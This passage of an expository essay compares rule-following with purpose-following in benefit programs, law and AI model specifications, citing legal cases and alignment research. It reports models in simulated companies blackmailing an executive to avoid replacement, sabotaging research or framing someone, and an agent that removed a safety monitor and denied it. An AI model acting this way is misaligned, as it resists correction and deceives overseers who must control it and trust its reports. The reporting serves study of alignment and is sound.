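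However, it supports a narrower claim than the argument about matching outputs needs. The scores came partly from the experts, who had already weighted each rule by how much it served the objectives. Tax and benefit rules have no such weights. The 65 answers were also a varied sample rather than a set of answers that follow the rules but defeat the objectives, so a scoring system could do well on them and still fail on answers of that kind.

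Konya and colleagues suggest using the scores to train models, but they did not test this. A model trained to raise its score might learn to give answers that score well without helping the user, and the correlation could then fall. They measured whether experts thought an answer served the objectives, but not whether anyone who received it felt better. The limitations they list include the small number of answers and the assumption that each rule works independently of the others.

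### Describing a dog and judging a violation

A system can also have the right rule and the right purpose but apply them to the wrong facts. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple codes for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and forum comments. Each code prohibited three features, and having any one of them was a violation.

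The researchers collected 2,000 pictures or comments for each code and had two groups of 20 people label each item. One group answered only factual questions, such as whether a dog was large, and the researchers then applied the code to their answers. The other group read the code and judged whether the item violated it. Logically, the two methods should give the same results, because the code depends only on the facts the first group was asked about.

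Under all four codes, people who described the facts gave answers that implied a violation more often than people who judged violations directly. For meals and dogs, the average share of people whose answers implied a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points higher in the group that described the facts. A possible explanation is that people who judge violations give close cases the benefit of the doubt, because a mistaken finding may harm someone, while a mistaken description is just a mistake. The difference remained when a further group was told what the descriptions were for.

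Models trained on the factual labels learned the labels' severity and found too many violations. Their accuracy in predicting people's direct judgments fell by about as much as if the researchers had corrupted 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels or discarded 50 to 95 per cent of the data.

Two people testing a system against the same code could therefore prepare different answer sheets. A model trained on factual labels might match the first sheet almost perfectly and do badly on the second. It isn't obvious which sheet is right. A landlord who bans large dogs to prevent accidents might want the strict one, while a tenant who could lose her home would prefer that someone considered the consequences before calling her dog large. Balagopalan and colleagues consider it an open question whether people should settle ambiguous facts before they judge, but argue that a system meant to reproduce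 human judgments of violations should learn from such judgments.

### Kant's honest shopkeeper

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price, so that even a child can safely buy from him. He does this because honesty is good for business. In Kant's view, he does what duty requires, but not because duty requires it, so his honesty has no moral worth. If only conduct matters, he is as well aligned as a shopkeeper who would always charge fairly out of respect for his customers.

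There are good reasons to accept that premise. The child gets the right change whatever the shopkeeper's motive. Kant was explaining when an action deserves moral credit, but a pensioner needs the correct payment whether or not the benefits program deserves credit. The law also mostly governs conduct, and a tax office accepts payment from people who resent paying. Good motives don't guarantee correct results either, since a shopkeeper who cares about his customers but is bad at arithmetic will overcharge some of them.

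On the other side of the argument, the self-interested shopkeeper may stop being honest when honesty is no longer profitable. On the day before he retires, a tourist who will never return hands him an unfamiliar banknote. Unless we know why he charged fair prices for years, they give us little basis for predicting whether he will cheat the tourist. Similarly, if a model refuses 40-year-olds only because they usually fail some other condition, its past refusals give us little basis for predicting how it will treat a 40-year-old who meets all the other conditions.

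The University of Alabama at Birmingham reports on a 2026 paper in *Nature* that applies this thought to AI. In it, a team that includes researchers at Google DeepMind distinguishes giving acceptable moral answers from moral competence, which means giving those answers for morally relevant reasons. They argue that competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". Someone who thinks that only conduct matters can accept this and keep the premise about alignment, because reasons would then matter as evidence of how a system will act in untested cases.

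A more demanding view holds that a system is aligned only if it also acts for the right reasons. The law sometimes supports this view, as when the Australian benefit cancellations were unlawful because no official had considered them. A defender of the view that only conduct matters can fairly reply that considering a case is part of an official's conduct, so failing to do it was wrong conduct.

The conduct view seems right for a simple benefits program with readable code, since the code leaves no further questions about its motives. With a trained model, the reasons behind its answers matter even on the conduct view, because a tester has to infer from past answers what the model will do next.

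Those reasons are difficult to find because a model can imitate the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes as the facsimile problem. Asking a model about its values doesn't solve this problem. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared the values that models stated with the actions they chose in 132 social settings and found that the two often disagreed.

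Having a model reason before it answers may not help either. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) compared models' stated values with the advice they gave to people facing dilemmas. In three of four models, the advice matched the stated values less closely when the model reasoned step by step first. Researchers can trace some of the internal causes of a model's answers, but their methods cannot yet confirm that a verdict rests on the morally important considerations, according to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026).

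## The case for holding a system to the rules

Many lawyers and some AI researchers think governments should usually not let their systems look past the rules to the purposes behind them, although the failures in Britain and the Netherlands may suggest otherwise. In their view, a system that keeps to the rules even when the result looks wrong is often doing what alignment should require.

Suppose the office that runs the hospital-visit benefit can choose between two programs. One applies the six conditions. The other uses the benefit's purpose to assess who needs the money and pays them, so it would pay the wife of an in-patient who lives 70 miles away. There are four main arguments for choosing the first.

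### Settling disagreements about values

People disagree about how much to spend on pensioners and whether marriage deserves special support. Somebody has to settle such questions before an office can pay benefits, and a legislature has the authority to settle them by making rules. A program that pays the wife 70 miles away, on the ground that relieving need matters more than saving money, reopens a question the legislature has settled, though nobody elected the program or its programmers. Kolt and colleagues point out that people who can't agree whether an act is right often still have a formal way to establish whether it is lawful.

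AI companies face the same difficulty with their own models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company doesn't train models to obey only the instructions it considers good for society, because that would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

The argument depends on the legislature having decided the point, and sometimes it hasn't. No minister decided that Danielle Johnson should lose benefit because her payday fell on a weekend, so a program that counted her wage in the right month would not have overridden anyone's judgement about values.

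But somebody has to tell the oversights from the bargains, and a rule's wording rarely helps. The distance condition in the hospital-visit benefit could be either. A court can hear arguments about this and has the authority to decide it. A program that guesses wrongly spends money the legislature refused to spend, and repeats the mistake for every claimant in the same position. This reply is persuasive for the distance condition but much weaker for the foundling clause in the British Nationality Act, because nobody disputed what that clause was for.

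### Predicting and contesting decisions

A pensioner whose wife has just gone into hospital wants to know whether the office will cover his fares. Under the six conditions, he can find out from his bank statement, his contribution record and a map. If the office refuses him because it thinks he lives 55 miles away, he can show that the distance is 45. He would have to guess how the program that decides by purpose would assess his need. If it refused him, he would have to persuade an official that the assessment was poor, with no fixed standard to point to.

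Kolt and colleagues give two reasons why legal systems make decision-makers justify their decisions. Justification lets outsiders oversee decisions they couldn't watch being made, and it respects the people affected as capable of reasoning about what happens to them. OpenAI defends detailed published rules on similar grounds, saying they help people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature".

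Predictability doesn't help people much when the result is bad, as Johnson found. But it did help her in court, because the judges counted it against ministers, and one ruling then covered everyone in her position. If a program had estimated a fair award separately for each claimant, the four women might have had no single regulation to challenge. Correcting a rule through the courts is slow, though, and this ruling came seven years after ministers made the regulation.

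### Errors and biases in discretion

The alternative to a crude rule is the judgment of the officials an office can find, not that of an ideally wise one. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of American asylum decisions, the legal scholars Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants, while another in the same court granted it to 88 per cent. Differences between the applicants could hardly explain so wide a gap.

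Even an official with good judgement can do worse than the rule. For the thousand invented applicants for the hospital-visit benefit, the six conditions give the wrong result, judged by the benefit's purpose, in 120 cases. Suppose an official who may depart from the conditions recognises 80 per cent of those errors, but also sees an error in 15 per cent of the 880 cases that the conditions get right. A more cautious official, who departs only when the result looks clearly wrong, catches 30 per cent of the real errors but makes a false correction in only 1 per cent of the other cases.

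| Official | Errors corrected | Errors created | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always applies the conditions | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Departs whenever the result looks wrong | 96 | 132 | 156 |
| Departs only when it looks clearly wrong | 36 | about 9 | about 93 |

The official who departs freely does harm because there are so many more cases in which the rule is right. If *e* is again the share of cases that the rule gets wrong, *h* the share of those errors that the official recognises, and *f* the share of correct results that the official mistakes for errors, departures reduce the total only when:

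h × e > f × (1 − e)

If *e* is 0.12 and *h* is 0.8, *f* has to stay below about 0.11. A better rule is harder to improve on case by case. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious. An office that thought it much worse to refuse a poor pensioner than to pay a rich one would tolerate more false corrections in the claimant's favour.

Rules can be biased too, as Eastleigh's swimming charge was, and the bias then affects everyone they cover. But Mr James could see the rule and challenge it in court. If the council had let pool attendants decide who looked poor, and they had been a little stricter with men, he would have needed the records of thousands of swimmers to prove the bias. This advantage applies only to decisions the rule controls. The Dutch tax office had a strict rule for repayments and still used nationality when it chose whom to investigate.

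A language model would make different errors from a set of officials. If one model decided every case, the gap between the two Miami judges would disappear, but any bias in the model would affect every applicant. The outputs of such models also vary partly at random, so the same claimant might succeed in the morning and fail in the afternoon, and Kolt and colleagues warn that this randomness could make official decisions more arbitrary.

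### Checking a system or trusting it

An auditor who has the six conditions and the facts of a claim can work out the right answer and compare it with the program's. The auditor has to judge whether the claimant needed help to check the program that decides by purpose. If they disagree, it isn't obvious which of them is wrong, so the office would largely have to trust the program. OpenAI wants its rules to be specific enough that readers can agree whether an answer follows them, and has published a set of tests that covers as many of the rules as possible.

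This argument works best for a hand-written encoding, which the auditor can read. For a trained model, Hernandez Delgado argues that the choice between anchoring it to law or to values matters less than whether it will reliably act on either. The evidence includes experiments at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in which researchers placed 16 advanced models in simulated companies. When the models faced replacement or a conflict over their goals, each sometimes did something harmful, such as blackmailing an executive. Explicit prohibitions reduced this behaviour but didn't stop it.

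Testing a trained model on rules can't guarantee that it will keep them, but a broken rule is easier to recognise than a bad decision by a system that follows purposes, which can pass for a difference of opinion. If a model told not to disclose confidential data leaks a blueprint, anyone who finds the leak knows that something has gone wrong.

### Following a rule that gives the wrong result

These arguments depend on a rule's record over many cases. An official may still correctly judge that the rule is plainly wrong for a particular claimant. In *Playing by the Rules*, Schauer describes this as an asymmetry of authority. The legislature has good reason to want officials to follow the rule every time, even though an official who is right about this claimant achieves nothing for them by obeying. The legislature can't write an instruction that only the officials who are right will act on.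 If it tells officials to depart from the rule when it is mistaken, they will depart when they think it is mistaken, and those who are wrong can be just as sure as those who are right.

Schauer acknowledges the tension, and part of his answer is that rules divide power between people. An official can refuse the claimant, think the refusal is a mistake, and still accept that the decision belongs to somebody else. Whether this is admirable depends on whether that other party deserves the power and on how bad the result is. Schauer therefore treats a rule as a strong presumption that an especially powerful reason can overcome, much as the cautious official in the table does.

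Unlike the official, the designers of a computer system decide how it will act before any claimant appears, so they have to choose one policy for all cases, as the legislature does. They can't know in which cases the system's doubts will be correct. If those doubts would be wrong too often, the designers have good reason to make the system follow the rule, even knowing that some claimants will get a bad result.

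### Law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues apply much of this reasoning to AI agents, which carry out tasks for a person or company with little supervision. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that obey their users even when the orders are unlawful. As Hernandez Delgado summarises the proposal, a law-following agent would pursue its user's aims only within the law and would refuse unlawful orders by design. Legislatures could impose duties directly on such agents without giving them rights. In high-risk uses, particularly in government, an agent would need to pass a legal compliance test before deployment.

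One argument for the proposal is that developers are not a representative sample of society, whereas law emerges from a political process. Hernandez Delgado thinks this is only partly true, because laws can lag behind social change, reflect the biases of dominant groups and conflict across borders.

Current models can at least recognise blatantly illegal requests. Hernandez Delgado cites an experiment in which researchers gave eight models 322 prompts designed to elicit violations of the laws of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90 per cent of the prompts. But these requests were overt, and an agent working for a bank would usually face subtler ones.

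### Does following the spirit turn back into value alignment?

An agent that aims only to follow the letter of the law can look for the nearest action that the wording doesn't prohibit. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) imagine trading programs that obey financial regulations to the letter while violating the spirit of the market's rules. Hernandez Delgado objects that if developers respond by telling the agent to follow the spirit, it needs moral or social reasoning, which brings back the disputes about values that law-following was meant to avoid.

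A system does need some understanding of values to follow the spirit of the law, as the objection says, but asking what one clause is for is much narrower than asking what would be best. A judge can work from the clause's wording, the rest of the Act and earlier rulings. The team that encoded the foundling clause found the right reading without first agreeing on a theory of justice. Kolt and colleagues suggest that AI systems could learn these methods of interpretation, including the principle that judges should avoid absurd readings. They mention a study that used similar methods to clarify the written principles developers use to guide language models.

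The objection succeeds in hard cases. Two English courts read the Universal Credit regulation differently within 18 months of each other, and the judges in *Riggs v. Palmer* divided over whether a murderer could inherit. An agent that faced either question before the courts had ruled would have found several reasonable answers and chosen among them partly on the basis of values. The law-following proposal therefore reduces the number of value judgements a system has to make, perhaps greatly, but leaves some of the most important ones.

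### Legal compliance as a lower bound

Kolt and colleagues make the more modest claim that compliance with law is a "lower bound" for safe and ethical AI, necessary but not sufficient. For instance, a system marketing a product shouldn't make fraudulent claims about it, even if the law of fraud doesn't technically apply to machines. But legislatures leave many matters unregulated, and a system could obey every law while doing nothing for its users' long-term health or well-being.

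It is easy to agree that compliance is not enough, but less clear that it is always necessary. Kolt and colleagues write that a robustly aligned system would not comply with laws supporting genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They also consider a driverless car that obeys every traffic law and so won't exceed the speed limit in a medical emergency. Legislators expect only partial enforcement of most laws, and a society in which machines always obeyed the law might be worse than one in which people occasionally break it.

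If an aligned system should sometimes break the law, compliance can't be strictly necessary. But Kolt and colleagues also warn that if systems had a general licence to choose which laws to follow, the law would apply unequally, people would find it harder to know what the law was, and the rule of law could erode. One response they mention is to align systems with international human rights law where national law violates it. That higher rule would deal with slavery but not with the speeding car, and it might not help with a tax law that harms a minority too weak to change it. A lower bound makes most sense as a presumption of Schauer's kind, with only a few exceptions for extreme cases.

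### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies publish documents about how they want their models to behave, and these documents combine rules with judgement. Anthropic's first constitution for Claude, from 2023, borrowed principles from sources as varied as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Kolt and colleagues note that it gave little guidance on what to do when its principles conflicted.

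In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic acknowledges that rules are more predictable and transparent than judgement, make violations easier to identify, and don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them. It still generally prefers to cultivate good values and judgement, because rules can't cover every situation and following them rigidly may defeat their purpose.

Anthropic also worries that training a model on a narrow rule could teach it something broader. If Anthropic taught Claude to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't help the person, Claude might learn to put protecting itself ahead of people's needs more generally. Anthropic therefore tries to explain the rules it does impose, an approach that researchers have begun to test. Anthropic also keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, including one on helping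 to create weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude is meant to follow these even when it can't immediately answer an argument for an exception.

OpenAI's Model Spec begins with instructions and who has the authority to give them. Some rules are fixed, but most are defaults that developers and users can change. For example, a model asked to write a business plan for a tobacco company should do so without demanding an ethical justification. OpenAI argues that greater intelligence won't make such rules unnecessary, because intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade one value against another. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have nothing definite to debate, and the model would make the decisions.

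In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to understand people's intentions and values so they can use judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human oversight.

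The new Spec states the dilemma clearly, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in the cases that nobody fully anticipated. But a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". OpenAI's example is a user who asks for help with an angry email. The model can point out that the user may regret sending it, but shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI applies the same approach to developers' instructions and to the Spec itself.

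Mowshowitz thinks that the Spec is still a set of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's constitution emphasises character and virtue, and that the October revision if anything widened the difference. Mowshowitz also complains that in many of the Spec's new examples, several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. Bench-Capon's training data had the same weakness, since most of the unsuccessful claimants failed several conditions at once.

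Edelman and colleagues have a more basic objection that applies to both companies' documents. They think values written as plain text lack the structure a system needs to reason reliably about new situations, and that developers end up relying on the model to interpret the words. They associate this approach with results such as an automated moderator banning members of minorities for reclaiming slurs.

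In a case like the hospital-visit benefit, the two documents are closer than their different emphases suggest. If the office told a model to apply the six conditions, neither company would want the model to pay the wife 70 miles away on its own initiative. Anthropic asks Claude to follow an employer's reasonable policies even when it disagrees, and to raise objections through legitimate channels. OpenAI asks its models to flag disagreements and to check an instruction with people who might not endorse it on reflection.

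### Referring the case to someone with authority

The office could build this behaviour into its program, which would apply the six conditions, report that the result seems to defeat the benefit's purpose, and pass the claim to an official with the power to act. Similarly, Kolt and colleagues note that under the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, an agent can have a duty to seek clarification from the person who gave the instructions. They suggest that AI assistants could work in the same way.

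Referring doubtful cases to officials can reduce the errors in the earlier table. The official who departed from the rule whenever a result looked wrong did so in 228 cases and left 156 errors. If a program with equally fallible judgement referred those 228 cases instead of deciding them, and the reviewing officials always got them right, only 24 errors would remain. A false alarm would take some of a reviewer's time but wouldn't cause a wrong payment, so a system can be much too unreliable to depart from a rule and still be useful for flagging cases where the rule may give the wrong result.

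However, if each review took an hour and a half, like a manual correction in Universal Credit, the 228 reviews per thousand claims would take 342 hours. An office under pressure might approve whatever the program first decided, which would make the referrals pointless.

To make good referrals, a system has to recognise things that the rules don't contain, including when a rule's wording conflicts with its purpose. Clear wording, such as a ban on vehicles, doesn't reveal that conflict. To flag the refusal of citizenship to a foundling, for example, a system would need to know what the clause was for.

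The system also has to determine what should happen while a case is pending. Elmer Palmer could have sold the farm before a court reached his case, so a program handling the estate should have held the property back. But withholding a benefit can do as much damage as wrongly paying one. A pensioner who wins her appeal in six months can recover her fares, but her husband may have died in the meantime. The system therefore has to distinguish mistakes that people can undo from those they can't.

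An objection must then reach someone who can act on it. A clerk who can't waive the distance condition can't help the wife 70 miles away, though the department could still collect such cases and ask the legislature to amend the rule. Australian officials also couldn't spare a jobseeker's payment until Parliament changed "must" to "may". Even someone with the power to act may do nothing. In the Dutch childcare case, the higher court ignored a letter from the Rotterdam judges.

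Finally, people must be able to believe the system's reports. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. A week before publishing the new version, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

Referral therefore requires some of the understanding of purposes and values that rule-following seemed to make unnecessary. Hernandez Delgado's objection still applies, but less strongly, because the system only has to notice a possible conflict and can leave somebody else to resolve it. Output match doesn't measure even this limited ability. A program that refers 96 of the 120 misfits and one that refers none would both score 100 per cent if they applied the six conditions perfectly. To tell them apart, a tester would have to choose claims in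 which the conditions defeat the benefit's purpose and look at what each program reports.

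## Giving a system the reasons behind the rules, and testing for them

A system can report that a rule is defeating its purpose only if it has some information about that purpose. Since the 1990s, researchers have supplied this information by hand, attaching values to the facts and rules in legal reasoning programs. AI companies now also train language models on text that explains why some actions are better than others.

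### A fox, some ducks and a shoal of pilchards

Lodowick Post was chasing a fox with his hounds across unowned land in New York State when Jesse Pierson, who could see the chase, killed the fox and took it. Post sued, and in 1805 the state's Supreme Court ruled for Pierson in *Pierson v. Post*. The majority held that a hunter doesn't own a wild animal until he has killed, mortally wounded or trapped it, because a looser rule would lead to endless quarrels. Judge Livingston dissented. He argued that a hunter in close pursuit should own the fox, because farmers wanted foxes dead and nobody would keep hounds if a stranger could take the prize at the last moment.

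The judges had two possible rules and no higher rule for choosing between them, so they looked at what each would achieve. The majority cared most about certainty over who owns what, while Livingston cared most about getting rid of foxes.

Donald Berman, a law professor, and Carole Hafner, a computer scientist, used the case in *Representing Teleological Structure in Case-Based Legal Reasoning* (1993), which argued that programs that compared cases only by their facts missed the purposes that make some facts matter. Two English cases show the difficulty. In *Keeble v. Hickeringill* (1707), Keeble made his living by luring ducks to a pond on his own land, and Hickeringill frightened them away with gunfire. Keeble won, although he hadn't caught the ducks. In *Young v. Hitchens* (1844), a fisherman had almost closed his net around a shoal of pilchards when a rival went in through the gap and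 took them, and the court ruled for the rival.

*A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values* (Bench-Capon and Sartor, 2003) turned the idea into a method that a program can follow. In simplified form, a researcher lists the facts that favour each side and labels each fact with the value that deciding for that side would serve. The program then infers from decided cases which values the courts preferred and applies those preferences to new cases.

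| Case | Values served if the pursuer wins | Values served if the other side wins | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pierson v. Post* | Getting rid of foxes | Certainty | Other side |
| *Keeble v. Hickeringill* | Earning a living, secure use of one's land | Certainty | Pursuer |
| *Young v. Hitchens* | Earning a living | Certainty, earning a living | Other side |

A program that copied the majority's rule from *Pierson* would decide against Keeble. The values explain both why he won and why the fisherman lost. Keeble's living and his land together outweighed certainty. The fisherman's rival was also earning a living, so that value supported both sides and certainty decided the case.

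Suppose a professional trapper on common land is about to catch a hare when a weekend hunter takes it. Earning a living is a reason to decide for the trapper, certainty is a reason to decide for the hunter, and none of the three cases required a choice between those two values alone. The program could build one theory in which the trapper wins and another in which he loses, and both would match every past decision. The values are also only labels to the program, so if a researcher had misread the majority's reasons in *Pierson* and attached the wrong value, nothing in the program would reveal the mistake.

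### Breaking a rule for the sake of its value

Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, asked when a computer agent should break a norm, or rule about conduct. Designers often make forbidden actions unavailable to an agent or give it a list of rules to obey. Bench-Capon and Modgil want agents to reason about the values that the norms serve, using arguments of this form: in these circumstances, this action would produce a new situation, which would achieve this goal and promote this value. Other arguments may count against the action, and the agent decides between them by how it ranks the values.

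Imagine that a fallen tree blocks a driverless car's lane on a quiet road. The law forbids crossing the solid line in the middle, with no exception for obstacles. The car has three options:

- It can wait, which obeys the law but strands its passengers.
- It can cross at normal speed, which gets them home but risks a collision.
- It can cross at walking pace with its lights on, which gets them home and preserves most of the safety that the line protects.

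A car that ranks safety first, its passengers' journey second and the letter of the law third will cross slowly. If it ranks the letter of the law above the journey, it will wait. The method therefore covers both whether to break a rule and how to break it.

Bench-Capon and Modgil acknowledge that the agent needs an acceptable set of values in an acceptable order, so somebody has to choose the order. The car can also misjudge the facts. If it often mistakes a queue of traffic for an obstacle, it will do more harm than good by crossing, like the official who departed too freely from the hospital-visit conditions.

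The ranking can partly account for this. If the benefit program ranks respect for the legislature's decisions above relieving need, it will not pay the wife who lives 70 miles away. It could still have a reason to refer her case, because a referral serves her need without overruling the legislature.

### Scoring a rule against a value

The wild-animal cases compare values but do not measure how well a rule serves one. Carles Sierra and colleagues proposed a formal measure in *Value Alignment: A Formal Approach* (2021), and Barez and Torr build on it. Their measure treats the world as a set of states and each course of events as a path from one state to the next. The score of a norm *n* for a value *v* is:

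D(n, v) = (1/|P|) Σₚ (1/|p|) Σᵢ R(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

P is the set of paths that the norm allows, and |p| is the number of steps in path p. R scores each step from −1 to 1 by how much it improves or worsens the state, judged by the value. The formula averages R over the steps of each path and then over the paths.

Suppose a claimant is in one of two states, unable to pay the fare or able to pay it, and the value is relief of need. Becoming able to pay scores 1, becoming unable to pay scores −1, and no change scores 0. Each step lasts a month, and a path ends when the claimant can pay.

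| Norm | Paths it allows | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in the first month | short → able | 1 |
| Pay by the end of the second month | short → able; short → short → able | (1 + ½) / 2 = 0.75 |
| Never pay | short → short | 0 |

An office that perfectly obeyed any one of these norms would score 100 per cent for obedience, but the norms themselves would score 1, 0.75 and 0. If the office ignored the first norm and paid nobody, the norm would still score 1, because the calculation covers only the paths that the norm allows. Barez and Torr contrast their measure with an earlier framework by Fagundes and colleagues, which evaluates how far an agent's behaviour complies with norms.

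The measure records changes, which leads to some odd scores. "Never pay" scores 0 when it leaves a claimant in need, and in Barez and Torr's example, "always drive slowly" scores 0 when it keeps a safe car safe. Comparing each norm with an alternative for the same situation helps. Barez and Torr define a relative score for this, which subtracts one norm's score from the other's.

Barez and Torr also treat all paths as equally likely, for simplicity. In their example, the path from safe to unsafe to an accident, which scores −0.3, would count as much as any other even if accidents were very rare. Averaging over people is also a problem, because a norm that helps one claimant and harms another equally scores 0, the same as a norm that affects nobody. Barez and Torr have not tested the measure on real data, and the hardest part of doing so would be assigning the numbers for R. That requires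 saying how much each outcome matters for fairness or relief of need, which is most of the work of applying the measure.

### Training a model to give reasons

Language models learn about values from text, without anyone assigning numbers to outcomes. In Anthropic's experiments with simulated companies, models sometimes blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) then tested what kind of training text works best. In *Teaching Claude Why*, they further trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

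The researchers began with about 10,000 examples that closely resembled these situations, and in every one the assistant declined to do the harmful thing. They then produced new answers to the same kind of case with extra instructions, such as telling the assistant to think carefully about its role and be open about uncertainty, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant still declined, but its answers now discussed the ethics of the choice. In a third set, the user, not the assistant, faced a dilemma and asked for advice, and the assistant gave a thoughtful reply based on Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

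| Further training | Amount of text, in tokens (word fragments) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Declining in cases like the test | about 30 million | 15% |
| Declining in such cases, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising people who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The most useful comparison is between 15 and 3 per cent. The assistant did the right thing in both sets of examples, so the sets would have scored equally well on its actions alone, yet the examples with reasoning reduced misbehaviour far more. The result was similar when Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 examples in each set.

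They also ran an automated audit, which looked for misconduct in a wider range of situations. Training on cases like the test did not improve the audit results, while training on the advice examples produced the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. A later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was trained on cases like the test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it. It still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model on which Anthropic used its newer methods.

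Another set of experiments used documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think the models did more than memorise the documents, because those that remembered the constitution best also tended to answer open questions in line with it and to blackmail less. But the models gave different answers when asked what "Claude" believes and what "you" believe.

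The researchers use "reasoning" to mean the explanation that the user sees. They turned off the model's private step-by-step thinking in these examples, so the experiment does not show that the model bases its decisions on the explanations it gives. The answers with reasoning may also have been better in other ways. The last step in making the advice examples was to have Claude rewrite each reply to fit the constitution, and when the researchers skipped it, misbehaviour rose from about 1 to 19 per cent. The rewriting could have improved both the advice and the reasons for it. Still, there would be no reason to expect a model that had learned only to decline particular offers to do better in an audit of different situations.

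OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result. OpenAI trained a model on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems, between its initial training and its final training as an assistant. The documents about bad behavior made the model behave worse in situations like those described, but that effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. In realistic tests of chat and independent work, the two kinds of document led to similar scores. Anthropic's gains lasted through later training, but it used different models and documents, so the two results don't contradict each other. They suggest that giving a model text about good conduct is not enough by itself, and that the content of the text and the later training both matter.

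### Twelve ways to read a rule

Even a model that has learned reasons has to interpret them. One principle in Anthropic's early constitution was to choose the response that is less risky for humanity in the long run, and readers might disagree about whether it applies to a question about cooking. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measured how much models differ in their interpretations. They rewrote 56 principles from the constitution as rules and had five openly available models judge whether the answers in real chatbot conversations complied.

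For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, one about equal treatment and another about wanting only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85 per cent of conversations. If developers used these models to grade answers during training, the trained model would learn different behaviour depending on which one graded its answers.

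He and colleagues measure disagreement by entropy, where P(y) is the share of judges who give answer y:

D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

For a yes-or-no question, the result is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. One dissenter among twelve judges gives about 0.41.

They tried two remedies that courts and legislatures also use. One was to give every model the same method of interpretation, such as reading the rule narrowly by its words or broadly by its purpose. They tested twelve methods on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. Disagreement was at or near its highest for all five rules when they specified no method, although some methods helped much more with one rule than with another.

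The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. In this experiment, one model judged each conversation twelve times, using a different method of interpretation each time, and a second model revised the rule's wording to bring the twelve verdicts closer together.

| Original rule: an answer must … | Revised rule: an answer must … | Disagreement before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
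| respect privacy, family, property and similar rights | not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| minimise overall threats to humanity | prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| minimise long-term risks for humanity | prioritise actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

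The rule about torture shows how small changes can have a large effect. A recipe for soup does nothing to discourage torture, so a literal reader could say that it breaks the original rule. It doesn't promote torture either, so everyone can agree that it complies with the revised rule. But an answer that describes a torture method neutrally might also comply with the revised rule, while the original required opposition to torture. Most of the seven people who reviewed the revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, though the change could matter a good deal for an answer like that.

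He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent verdicts may not match what the rule's makers intended. The three Australian coders who agreed on their terms before encoding the Copyright Act had the same problem.

### Do models follow the letter more than judges do?

The models in that study leaned towards broad readings when they had no instructions. Experiments that put a model in the position of a judge have found something closer to the opposite. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The case came in four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either agreed with precedent or did not.

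Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, and sympathy did not. Law students had responded the same way, but the judges had done the reverse. Posner and Saran (2025) report in their summary of the work, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, that even when they told the model to consider sympathy, it acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

Posner later described another experiment, on which state's or country's law should govern a dispute. According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the models applied the rules without a mistake, while the human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. Posner thinks this strictness may be a weakness, because experienced judges know when a rule would give a bad result. He also asks whether anyone would want law students as judges.

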